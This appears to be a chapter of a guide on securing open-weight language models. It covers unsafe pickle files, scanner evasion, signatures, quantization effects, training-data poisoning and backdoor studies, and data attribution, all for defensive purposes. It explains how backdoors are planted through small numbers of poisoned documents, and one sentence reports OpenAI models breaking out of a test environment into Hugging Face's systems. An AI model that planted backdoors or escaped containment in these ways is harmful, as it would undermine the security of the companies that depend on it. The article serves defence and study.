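A chat template is a short program that puts control tokens around each message so that the model receives the conversation in the format used in training. Templates can also add text. For example, Qwen's template inserts a sentence introducing the assistant as Qwen if the application supplies no rules. An outsider who could edit the template could insert any other sentence there, and an analyst who had checked only the 4 GB file would miss it.

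The Python file is for networks whose design isn't yet in Transformers, a common library for loading language models. Transformers runs such code only if the application turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The library already includes Qwen's design, so the company can leave the setting off.

*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* lists nine usual steps for using a downloaded model, from choosing a repository to deploying the model. One step is to check that the model fits the company's software and hardware, but no step covers checking who made the files or whether anyone has changed them. The article recommends adding such checks.

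### Why loading a pickle can run a program

Python programs often have to save an object, such as a table of weights, and restore it later. Python's built-in format for this purpose is pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and a small interpreter called the Pickle Virtual Machine carries them out when a program loads the file, as *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a paper comparing different implementations of the format, explains. Some of these instructions fetch a function by name and call it. In plain words, a harmless file might contain this:

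```
1. fetch the function named "print"
2. take the text "hello"
3. call the function with that text
4. stop
```

Anyone who loads the file sees the word "hello". Another file could name a function that deletes documents or connects to an outsider's computer. Python would call that function during loading, before the model had produced any tokens, and with all the permissions of the program that opened the file. On the company's server, that program can read internal documents and send email.

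PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building neural networks, has long saved models as .pt or .pth files, which contain pickles. Snyk's *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats* points out that the object formats built into Java, R and Julia have a similar weakness. PyTorch relies on a pickle's ability to call functions, because it restores each table of weights by calling one of its own functions. A scanner that rejected every file containing a call would therefore reject nearly all harmless models too.

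The safetensors format has no instructions at all. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each table, and everything after it is raw numbers. The learned access check, with its finished weights of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, fits into 75 bytes:

```
bytes 1-8     55   (the length of the header)
bytes 9-63    {"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[3],"data_offsets":[0,12]}}
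bytes 64-75   AB AA AA 3E   AB AA AA 3E   AB AA 2A 3F
```

F32 means each number takes 32 bits, or four bytes, and the last line contains the three weights in that form. A loader reads the header as text and copies the numbers into memory. The file cannot specify a function for the loader to call.

But the file still contains the flaw. With these weights, the check admits a stranger who sits down at an office computer, and any file scanner would pass them. The repaired check, with weights of 1, 1 and 0, has the same header and differs only in the last 12 bytes. A language model's file is larger, but scanning it doesn't reveal this kind of flaw either. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a safetensors file can store those altered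 parameters as correctly as the original ones.

Other formats, such as ONNX, fall between pickle and safetensors. ONNX stores the network's structure together with its parameters, which makes it easy to move a model between programs. With safetensors, the structure comes from the configuration file and the library, and the analyst can read both. Snyk considers ONNX safer than pickle, but warns that an ONNX model can include custom layers that need their own code.

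### Unsafe files and the scanners that look for them

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosted 2.7 million in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer*. Many publishers there have moved to safetensors, but pickles remain common. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of the site over time, found that 21 per cent of models existed only as pickles. These pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Users downloaded them more than 400 million times a month.

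*PickleFuzzer* cites a larger figure of 2.1 billion monthly downloads in March 2025 for repositories with pickle models, up from 500 million two years earlier. This figure presumably includes repositories that also offer a safetensors copy. Publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model, as the tuning firm did, and a program with the wrong settings may load the old file.

More recently, *DITTO* (2026) found 9,544 pickle files in 929 repositories, or 9.3 per cent of the recently created, popular ones it examined. One of these pickles, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. The two studies chose their models differently, so the lower percentage is only weak evidence that the format is disappearing.

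Hugging Face runs several scanners over uploaded files and displays a warning if any of them finds something suspicious. *DITTO* gives the labels for 8,859 of the pickle files: 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A company that blocked only the "unsafe" files would accept the 34 per cent labelled "caution", which the scanners couldn't clear. If it blocked those as well, it would lose many files that are probably harmless.

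A scanner's "safe" label can also be wrong. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) tested four scanners: two open-source tools and two services on Hugging Face. It identified 22 ways that common software ends up loading a pickle. The best scanner covered three of them, and only partially. In a second test, the researchers put less familiar dangerous functions into standard pickle files, which all four scanners can read. The weaker scanners missed all or nearly all of these files.

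Most of the scanners check for functions on a list of those known to be dangerous, but Python and its libraries contain so many functions that an attacker can usually find a dangerous one that isn't listed. A scanner could instead accept only approved functions, but it would then reject harmless models that need unusual ones. The researchers built their files to escape detection, so their results show what a competent attacker could get past those versions of the scanners, but don't measure what share of the malicious files already on Hugging Face the scanners catch. *ShadowPickle* (2026) has since presented another set of evasive attacks.

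A scanner's warnings also need interpretation. Guardian, a scanner made by the security company Protect AI, examined 4.47 million model versions in its first six months on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, discusses a subset of these findings, Guardian's reports of suspicious extra branches in a network's structure. The survey treats the branches as suspicious rather than confirmed because nobody had publicly shown that any of them could be activated.

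For most companies, requiring safetensors is simpler than judging whether each pickle is safe. If a model exists only as a pickle, the analyst can convert it on a machine with no network connection and no confidential files, then move only the safetensors copy to the server. Malicious code in the pickle might alter the model's weights during the conversion, but the copy cannot run code when the server loads it.

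### Flaws in the loading and serving software

PyTorch's `weights_only` setting makes loading pickles safer by restricting the file to a short list of approved functions. In April 2025 the PyTorch project disclosed that a specially made file could run code even with the setting turned on. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32434, affects version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixes it.

A company that has stopped using pickle files can still be exposed to pickle through the software that runs its models. vLLM, an open-source program that serves language models to many users at once, contained such a flaw, CVE-2025-32444, from version 0.6.5 until version 0.8.5 fixed it. Only installations that used vLLM with Mooncake, a system for moving a model's stored keys and values between machines, were vulnerable. They accepted pickled data over unprotected network connections, so anyone who could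 reach those connections could run code on the server, whatever the format of the model file.

Flaws like these are serious, but the analyst's task is clear. The advisory lists the affected versions, the conditions under which the flaw matters, and the version that fixes it. She looks up the company's versions in the SBOM for AI, checks the settings, and upgrades the software.

Sometimes the library itself comes from an attacker. Childress and colleagues list a December 2022 attack on PyTorch's nightly builds, test versions that the project publishes every day. The builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. An outsider uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and Python's installer downloaded the public one instead. The malicious package collected information from the machines it ran on and sent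 it out. Anyone who used the installer to get a nightly build for Linux between 25 and 30 December could have received it. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

A scan of the model's files would have missed this attack. A better defence is to record the exact version and hash of every package after testing it, and to set the installer to refuse anything else. This protects a company from replacements that appear after its tests, but not from a package that was already malicious when the company approved it.

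### Hashes and signatures

The company's bill of materials already records a hash of the model file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash has 64 characters whatever the size of the file, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The comparison is simple:

```
if sha256(downloaded_file) == expected_hash:
    accept the file
```

The value of the hash check depends on where `expected_hash` came from. If the analyst copies it from the same web page as the model, an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. Such access is a realistic concern. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's production systems.

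A digital signature solves part of this problem. The publisher signs the model with a private key and gives everyone the matching public key to check the signature. An intruder could still replace the model on the sharing site, but could not sign the replacement in the publisher's name without the private key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, applies this to whole model folders in its OpenSSF Model Signing specification.

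1. The publisher's program calculates a hash for each file in the folder, including the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. The publisher releases the manifest and signature in one small file alongside the model.
5. The customer's program checks the signature against the publisher's public key.
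6. It calculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. The check fails if someone has changed, removed or added a file, unless the customer told the program to ignore that file.

Publishers can also sign through Sigstore, a free service, so they don't have to protect a key for years. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for an account, such as an email address, and records the signature in a public log. The customer then specifies the account she expects the signature to come from, rather than a key.

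She has to specify one or the other. Anyone can sign a model with their own key, so a "signature valid" message is useless unless it also identifies the right signer. If the tuning firm's name is well known, an impostor could publish a copy under a similar name with a valid signature.

A valid signature from the expected signer shows that someone who controlled the firm's key or account approved this exact set of files, and that the files haven't changed since. But the firm may have trained the model on planted examples without knowing it. An intruder may have altered the parameters on the firm's computers before an employee signed them, or stolen the key. An old model with a known problem also keeps its valid signature after the firm releases a better one.

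The signature doesn't establish the model's origins either, because a publisher may combine parameters, training data and a tokenizer from several organisations. Cisco's *models dont have passports* calls this "provenance entanglement" and points out that you can't fully tell how a model was made from the name on its release.

### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on the risks of open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced it on Microsoft's security blog, in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, as a guide for businesses that provides a shared classification of risks, evaluations and controls. According to Help Net Security, the classification has five categories, including cybersecurity, and 30 narrower types of risk.

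The paper advises companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before studying its behavior, to confirm that the file they received is the one the publisher released. Behavioral testing cannot replace this check, because any amount of testing shows only how the file behaves. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

This order keeps the analyst from relying on test results for the wrong model. If she spent a month testing the assistant and someone replaced the model file the night before it went into service, her results would describe a model that the company isn't using. Qwen's published test results would be equally misleading if she had unknowingly downloaded an altered copy of its model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that in December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk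 Bench, a set of model-testing tools it developed with Microsoft and others. The tools are useful for the second half of the advice, once the company knows which files it is testing.

The paper's advice works best when the customer has reason to trust the publisher. A signature from an unknown firm is just as valid mathematically, but it gives the customer much less reason to use the model than one from a large laboratory, which has a reputation and staff who can answer questions. A signature also covers only the files that training produced, and researchers at F5 Labs, whom Help Net Security quotes, say that customers of open-weight models have no guarantee that the training process was intact.

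### From the checked file to the running model

After all these checks, several programs and a processor still have to turn the file on the server's disk into the function that answers an employee's question.

```
approved file -> loader -> expansion of the 4-bit numbers
              -> compiler -> processor -> scores -> choice of token
```

The tuning firm had already changed the model once by compressing it. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the compression program moves each parameter to the nearest value available. This can create a flaw in the learned access check. Suppose a developer has trained the office weight down to 0.47, which keeps strangers out because the score must exceed 0.5. If the available values are 0.13 apart and the nearest one to 0.47 is 0.52, the compressed check admits every stranger at the office.

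Real compression programs limit this damage by choosing separate scales for small groups of parameters, and most of a compressed language model's answers remain similar to the original's. But a small change in the scores can alter one token, and every later token depends on it. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compression, like fine-tuning, can weaken a model's built-in protections without making it worse at its tasks. A company that measured only the quality of the assistant's email summaries might not notice that its protections had weakened.

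On the server, a compiler then rearranges the network's arithmetic to run quickly on a particular processor. In exact arithmetic the new order would give the same answer. Computers round after each step, however, and the order affects the rounding. With one common 16-bit format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049 and rounds it down. The result therefore depends on which numbers the processor adds first:

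```
(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048
2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050
```

Differences like this are normal and usually harmless, but they can make two servers give different answers from the same file. The settings for choosing a token can also change the answers. An assistant that always takes the highest-scoring token may behave differently from one that picks at random among likely tokens.

Childress and colleagues describe demonstrations in which compromised compilers or conversion tools changed a finished model's behaviour, and they warn that processors could be compromised too. A signature on the original model file would still be valid in all these cases.

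The analyst therefore has to examine the version that will run. She tests the compressed model with the same library, compiler, chat template and settings that employees will use, preferably on the same type of processor. She records all of these details along with the hash of the model file. If the company later upgrades the library to remove a vulnerability, she repeats at least some of the tests.

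She can also keep a fixed set of prompts, run them on both the production server and a plain, uncompiled copy of the same compressed model, and compare the scores. Small differences are expected, but large ones may be caused by a wrong file, a wrong setting or a faulty compiler. This comparison could easily miss a change that affects only rare inputs, since her prompts probably wouldn't include them.

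The processor is the hardest part to check, because the company rents it. Some cloud providers offer remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded. The company can compare that statement with the versions it approved, but it still has to trust the processor that produced the statement.

### Checking the example's files

The company's analyst begins with the two files that could run a program. She deletes the old pickle file and the Python file, because the assistant needs neither, and sets the application to load only safetensors files and keep `trust_remote_code` off. She does not try to determine whether either deleted file was malicious.

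She compares the small files with those in Qwen's original folder. Fine-tuning on business correspondence gives no reason to change the tokenizer, and the hash of the firm's tokenizer file matches Qwen's. The configuration file differs only in the lines that describe the compression. The chat template contains an extra instruction to use a formal business style. The firm confirms that it added the instruction, so she keeps it. The comparison takes less than an hour because a person can read these files.

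Next she checks the software. The server has PyTorch 2.5.1, which contains the vulnerability CVE-2025-32434. The assistant no longer loads pickle files, so the flaw is not an immediate danger, but another program on the server might load one later. She upgrades PyTorch, pins the version and hash of every package, and reruns the company's tests.

The parameter file is harder to check. Its hash can't match any of Qwen's, because fine-tuning and compression changed the numbers. The firm didn't sign its release, so she asks for the hash by telephone, using the number in the contract instead of the one on the sharing site. The hash the firm gives her matches that of her download, which makes a substitution on the site very unlikely. She asks the firm to sign future versions, and it promises to do so. Until it does, she follows the advice of Microsoft and NVIDIA and lists the file's integrity as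 an open risk. She also notes that she has only the firm's word that it started from Qwen's model and trained it on business correspondence.

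## Tracing the training data and the model's history

The analyst now knows which file the company runs, but she has only the tuning firm's account of how it made the file. With ordinary software she could ask for the source code. The closest equivalent for a learned program is its training data. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* tell developers that their data and labels "determine the logic of your model", so whoever collects or labels the data directly influences the model's behaviour.

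The developer of the learned access check could have fixed it without editing its weights by hand, by adding a row to the log for a stranger at the office, marked "refused". Training on the four rows produces weights of 1, 1 and 0, which match the owner's rule. If somebody had marked the same row "allowed", training would have produced 0, 0 and 1, and the check would have admitted everyone at the office and nobody else.

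### Where the comparison with source code fails

Source code determines what a program does, but the same training data can produce different networks. Training of the access check began with all three weights at zero and ended at 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67. If the office weight begins at −1 instead, training on the same three rows ends at 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, and this check decides all eight possible requests correctly. Both versions fit the log perfectly, so nobody could tell from the log alone which one the developer had.

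Developers start large networks from random numbers and shuffle the training data, using a number called a seed to fix these choices. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers tried to plant a hidden behaviour in 161 fine-tuning runs of a model with 4 billion parameters. When the amount of planted data was close to the minimum that worked, whether a run learned the behaviour depended on the seed, and the training error did not show whether it had.

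A training example is also harder to interpret than a line of code, because its effect depends on the other examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

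Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as on the mixture still produced no German, and training on twenty times as many lists produced at most 4 per cent German.

The access check's arithmetic helps to show what may be going on. Suppose a model scores its tendency to use German like this:

```
score = t × (the task is a number list) + m × (the user is Michael)
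```

In the original lists, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can attribute the German tendency to either. If t and m start at zero, training brings each to 0.5. The added lists have the task without Michael and without the German tendency, which pushes t to 0 and m to 1. These innocent examples therefore lead the model to associate the tendency with Michael. Clarke and colleagues propose a similar model, in which training on the original lists alone favours the task over the name.

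A reviewer who read the 5,000 lists would see only numbers. If she trained a test model on them, she would find nothing either.

This experiment relies on subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*. A model can pick up another model's traits, such as a liking for owls, from number sequences unrelated to those traits. According to Nature Asia's summary, the traits in the study were simple, and nobody yet knows how the data carry them.

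The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested it mainly on Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the example's base model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves each original table of weights unchanged and learns two thin tables whose product it adds to the original. For one of Qwen's large MLP tables, thin tables of rank 8 hold 180,224 numbers, against 67.9 million in the full one. The transfer of traits was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also largely disappeared when they changed the text that preceded each conversation.

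Clarke and colleagues used LoRA for their language models, so the German result may depend on LoRA. But they saw the same pattern in a small image classifier with every weight trained, and in a language model trained on visible clues. When the training data had 600 outdated bird names given to Michael, at most 10 per cent of the model's answers to him had a nineteenth-century manner. Adding 20,000 examples of modern names given to other users raised the figure to 72 per cent. The evidence that examples act in combination is therefore stronger than the evidence that traits pass through plain numbers.

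### The arithmetic of review

Even an imperfect reading of the data might catch something, if anyone had time to do it. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives the size of the pre-training data, the text from which the models first learned to predict tokens, as 18 trillion tokens. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words per minute, the sum is:

```
18 trillion tokens × 0.75            = 13.5 trillion words
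13.5 trillion words / 250 per minute = 900 million hours
900 million hours / 2,000 per year   = 450,000 person-years
```

A staff of 10,000 would need 45 years to read the training text, so Qwen used its earlier models instead. They scored the text for quality, sorted it by subject and helped to reduce the overrepresented material from shops, social media and entertainment. Other Qwen models wrote some of the data on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Qwen's report describes these steps, but its section on pre-training data doesn't name any website the text came from.

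An analyst could read a sample of the training data to learn its common features. The sample would probably miss rare ones, and a small number of documents can be enough to plant a behaviour in the model.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), then the largest experiment on poisoned pre-training data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was therefore trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest.

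The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, into the training text. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. In total, they trained 72 models, with three random seeds for every combination.

The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which rises as the tokens in a text become less predictable. A rise of 50 already makes the text visibly worse.

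The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200 after the trigger. The table shows what share of the training text those 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) make up. The last row is included for comparison, and the study did not test that case.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
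| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| Qwen2.5, for comparison | 18 trillion | 0.0000023% |

Before this study, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because their datasets are larger. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. They saw the same in smaller experiments with a model that switched from English to German, and in fine-tuning experiments with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

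If the count of 250 documents also held for Qwen's data, reading a sample would be nearly useless. Suppose the 18 trillion tokens come in documents of 1,000 tokens each. One person would need 25 years to read a million documents chosen at random, and the chance that the sample included any of the 250 would be about 1.4 per cent.

But the result may not carry over. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 2,400 tokens per parameter if its training covered the whole dataset, while no model in the main experiments was trained on more than 40. Souly and colleagues tried only a few behaviours and did not test whether the gibberish would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic adds in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or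 for more complex behaviours, such as writing flawed code. Anthropic also argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting particular text into a developer's dataset, rather than producing enough documents.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate whether planted text survives web crawling and a developer's filters. They conclude that outsiders could get text into training data by adding it to other people's web pages.

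*SilentCall* confirmed that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data in fine-tuning too, but the number needed was higher. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples learned the behaviour, whatever their share, and success became common only from about 1,000.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful behaviour in the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, and it survived all the clean training that followed. However, their main experiments used about 500,000 planted documents, which made up 0.1 per cent of the text. In a single run with 2,500 planted documents, the behaviour appeared on only 1.4 per cent of the test prompts, even though the model had 32 attempts at each.

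The figure of 250 applies to one easy behaviour in one set of models. Other behaviours needed more, and nobody has established the number for a model like Qwen's. Even so, an owner can't assume that a huge dataset will dilute a small amount of bad text enough to make it harmless.

### Records of data and lineage

Since reading the data is impractical, an analyst can ask for records of it. The NCSC recommends keeping datasets under version control, so that developers can see what changed and return to a version they trust. Without such records, it notes, they may be unable to tell a malicious change from a legitimate update. The NCSC advises against using untrusted data except as a last resort, because researchers have tested the methods for finding poisoned examples mainly in academic settings.

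A hash of the dataset is useful even when the data are secret. The tuning firm may be unable to show its clients' letters to the company, but it can hand over the hash today. If an incident occurs next year, the firm can open the collection to an investigator, who recalculates the hash to check that the firm hasn't removed any letters. The hash doesn't prove that the firm trained the model on those letters and nothing else.

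Publishers can also declare a model's lineage on its Hugging Face page by naming the base model they started from, but they may make a mistake or lie.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

An analyst who has the parameters of both a model and its declared base model can check the declaration herself. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so the fine-tuned model's parameters closely resemble the base model's. Two models trained from different random initial parameters lack this resemblance, even if they learned from the same text.

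An analyst can measure how similar two models' weights are by the correlation between corresponding tables, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated numbers. A large MLP table in Qwen's model has 67.9 million entries. If two tables of that size had independent entries, their correlation would typically be about 0.0001. A fine-tuned and compressed copy should have a correlation close to 1 with the original.

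Real entries aren't fully independent, so a careful test instead relies on the order of the 18,944 numbers inside each MLP. That order is arbitrary, because swapping two positions along with their weights doesn't change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason for separately trained models to share the same order. The analyst computes the similarity of the two models, then recomputes it after each of 999 random reorderings of one of them. If the models were trained separately, the original order would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the best match.

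A publisher who wanted to hide a model's ancestry could reorder the positions in its parameter tables before release, and the analyst would have to match them up again before comparing. The comparison also misses a model that learned by imitating another model's answers, because the two share no parameters. If a supplier offers the model only over the internet, the analyst has no tables to compare. She can compare answers, but similar answers are weaker evidence of shared ancestry, since many models learn from the same web text.

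The test doesn't show which model was derived from the other, or every step in between. A model that matches Qwen's could have come straight from Qwen or passed through three other firms first. If those firms published their versions, the analyst can look for the closest match. Compression makes this harder, because rounding to 4 bits can change a parameter more than the fine-tuning did.

### Why retraining rarely confirms a developer's account

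The obvious way to check that certain data produced a certain model is to train the model again on that data. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Qwen's model uses 7 billion parameters per token and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so retraining it would take about 7.6 × 10²³ operations. A processor that completes 400 trillion useful operations per second would need 60 years. A thousand of them would need about three weeks, which a government or a large company could afford.

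Even with enough money, nobody outside Qwen could repeat the training, because Qwen hasn't published the data. They would also need the training program, its settings, the random seed and the order of the text. Even with all of these, the retrained model would probably differ from Qwen's file, because small rounding differences between processors grow over many steps. A mismatch would therefore not show that Qwen had given a false account.

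Developers could make checking easier by saving the parameters at regular intervals. An inspector could then pick one interval, repeat only that stretch of training, and see whether the result comes close to the next saved copy. This takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to repeat the whole training run, but the developer still has to provide the data, and the inspector has to decide how much difference to accept.

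Fine-tuning is far easier to repeat. Suppose the tuning firm used 6,000 letters of 300 words each and trained on them three times. At the same processing speed, a repeat would take about a quarter of an hour on one processor. One person could read all the letters in three weeks. The only obstacle is that the firm may be unwilling to provide them.

### Linking an answer to training examples

Data attribution traces an answer back to the training examples that contributed to it. The simplest method is to remove an example, train again and see what changes. In the access check, the stranger at the office gets a score of 0.67. Training without the owner's row lowers his score to 0.5, and the check refuses him. Removing the administrator's row has the same effect.

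Nobody can afford to retrain a large model for each example, so researchers use estimates. Influence functions, the best-known kind, start from the finished weights:

```
influence of example z on a score
  ∝ (slopes of the score) × H⁻¹ × (slopes of the error on z)
```

The Hessian, H, records how quickly the slopes of the average error change as the weights change. Another method adds up how much each example changed the score at each step of training. The methods give the following results for the access check.

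| Row in the log | Drop in score after retraining without it | Influence function | Sum over training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner at the office | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Administrator at the office | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Stranger outside | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The influence function gives zero everywhere because the finished check makes no error on any row, so the slopes of the error are all zero. The sum over steps divides the whole score of 0.67 between two rows, although removing either one lowers it by only 0.17. Language models don't fit their data perfectly, so an analyst can learn something about them from influence functions. But the functions' results are approximations in large models too, and checking them properly would require the retraining they are meant to avoid.

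All three methods also fail to find the missing row, because attribution can only rank existing rows. Both rows that have an effect are correct, and deleting either would lock its user out of the office.

For a large model, computing the slopes for every example takes about as much computation as training, and storing them at 16 bits takes 15.2 GB per example. Practical tools therefore shorten the list of candidates first, often by looking for text that resembles the answer, or keep only a compressed summary of the slopes. A summary loses detail, and a search for similar text would never connect an answer in German with a list of numbers.

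### Open weights without open data

Many developers publish their parameters and keep their data private. People disagree about whether anyone can audit such a model.

On one view, a model can't be properly inspected if its training data is withheld. McGraw's black-box argument supports this view, and the 250-document study adds another reason. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the planted text first and the defender can examine both the dataset and the model afterwards. A company that has only the parameters can examine only the model. If it also had the data, it could follow up a warning about a particular phrase by having a computer search the 18 trillion tokens for it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, publishes the training data of its OLMo models and offers a tool that searches the data for passages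 that match a model's answer word for word.

Others think the real remedy is attested lineage, in which each maker signs a statement of what went into a model and what came out. They can point out that even if the training data were open, it would take 450,000 years to read and might look innocent.

```
hash of base model + hash of dataset + hash of training program
    -> hash of fine-tuned model        signed by the tuning firm
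hash of fine-tuned model + compression settings
    -> hash of compressed model        signed by the tuning firm
```

A firm that fine-tunes a model could sign a statement listing the datasets and earlier models it used, without publishing any of the training text. If someone later finds planted text in a dataset, every company can then check whether its models were trained on that dataset, directly or through an earlier model. Hu and colleagues also want developers to treat the origin of pre-training data as part of an agent's security.

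A signed statement about the training data can be false, since the firm could list one dataset and train on another unless an inspector repeats part of the training or trusted hardware records it. If 250 planted documents were in the dataset from the start, even an accurate statement would include them under a valid hash.

As supporters of lineage point out, publishing data doesn't amount to checking it, but it does let others check it. A company can use lineage to learn that its model descends from a suspect dataset, but only someone with the data can find out what the dataset contained. The company has neither the lineage nor the data for Qwen's pre-training text.

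### What the analyst can learn about the example model

The analyst asks the tuning firm for the uncompressed version of its model, the letters, and the letters' hash. The firm sends the uncompressed model and the hash but refuses to share the letters, citing client confidentiality.

She compares the uncompressed model with Qwen's published files, then repeats the firm's compression to confirm that it yields the file on the firm's server. When she subtracts Qwen's tables from the firm's, each difference is almost exactly the product of two thin tables, which is what LoRA produces.

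| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model descend from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct? | Yes | Comparison of parameters |
| How did the firm fine-tune it? | With LoRA | The shape of the differences |
| Did the firm use business letters? | Unconfirmed | The firm's word |
| Can the firm swap the letters later without detection? | No | The recorded hash |
| Did those letters alone produce the changes? | Unknown | Would need the letters and a repeat of the training |
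| Did another model write some of the letters? | Unknown | Would need the firm's records |
| Which websites did Qwen use? | Unknown | Qwen hasn't published them |
| Did anyone plant text in Qwen's data? | Unknown | Would need the data, and might remain unknown even then |
| Which training text led to a particular answer? | Unknown | Would need the data |

She updates the bill of materials with the fine-tuning method and the hash of the letters. She also asks the company to add a clause to its next contract with the firm allowing an independent inspector to read the letters and repeat the fine-tuning.

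## Testing the model with inputs

Much of the assistant's history is missing from the records, but the analyst can still run the model and see what it does. She has to decide which inputs to try, how to recognise a failure, and what she can conclude if she finds none.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose she takes 10,000 emails at random from the company's archive, gives each one to the assistant with an ordinary question, and sees no failure. The failure rate may be zero, or it may be too small for 10,000 tests to reveal. If the assistant fails on a share p of such emails, the chance that n independent tests all pass is

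```
(1 − p)^n
```

With p = 0.0003 and n = 10,000, the chance of a clean result is 5 per cent, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. After a clean result, statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0003. For n tests, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
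|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

When a model makes no errors in testing, a careful report gives the upper limit on its error rate rather than a rate of zero. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests models on school mathematics problems, gives a limit of 0.00053 per cent for models that made no errors in a million tests. This is higher than 3/n because it uses a stricter confidence level.

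The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If 9,000 of the 10,000 emails were copies of one newsletter, the full set would count as little more than 1,000 tests. The calculation also assumes that the analyst notices every failure. If her method catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Testing one answer per email may not be enough either, because the assistant picks among likely tokens at random and can answer the same email differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Qwen model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the highest-scoring token. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 63.9 per cent of the requests produced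 at least one harmful answer.

Another model judged the answers, and even a rare error could greatly inflate the result. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a figure of about 63 per cent. Its real error rate was probably much lower, since it found harmful answers to only 17.9 per cent of the requests when it assessed Olmo-3-7B.

### Why the limit fails against an attacker

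The 3/n limit applies to inputs drawn at random, but an attacker chooses which inputs to send. Suppose the learned access check gets one case wrong, a stranger at an office computer, and that one request in 100,000 is of this kind. A random sample of 10,000 requests has a 90 per cent chance of including no such request, so the check would probably pass the test, even though an attacker could make that request at any time.

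The company's archive has the same gap. It contains messages that people wrote for ordinary reasons, so a clean result on 10,000 of them is almost no evidence about a message written to make the assistant fail. The overall failure rate depends on both kinds of sender:
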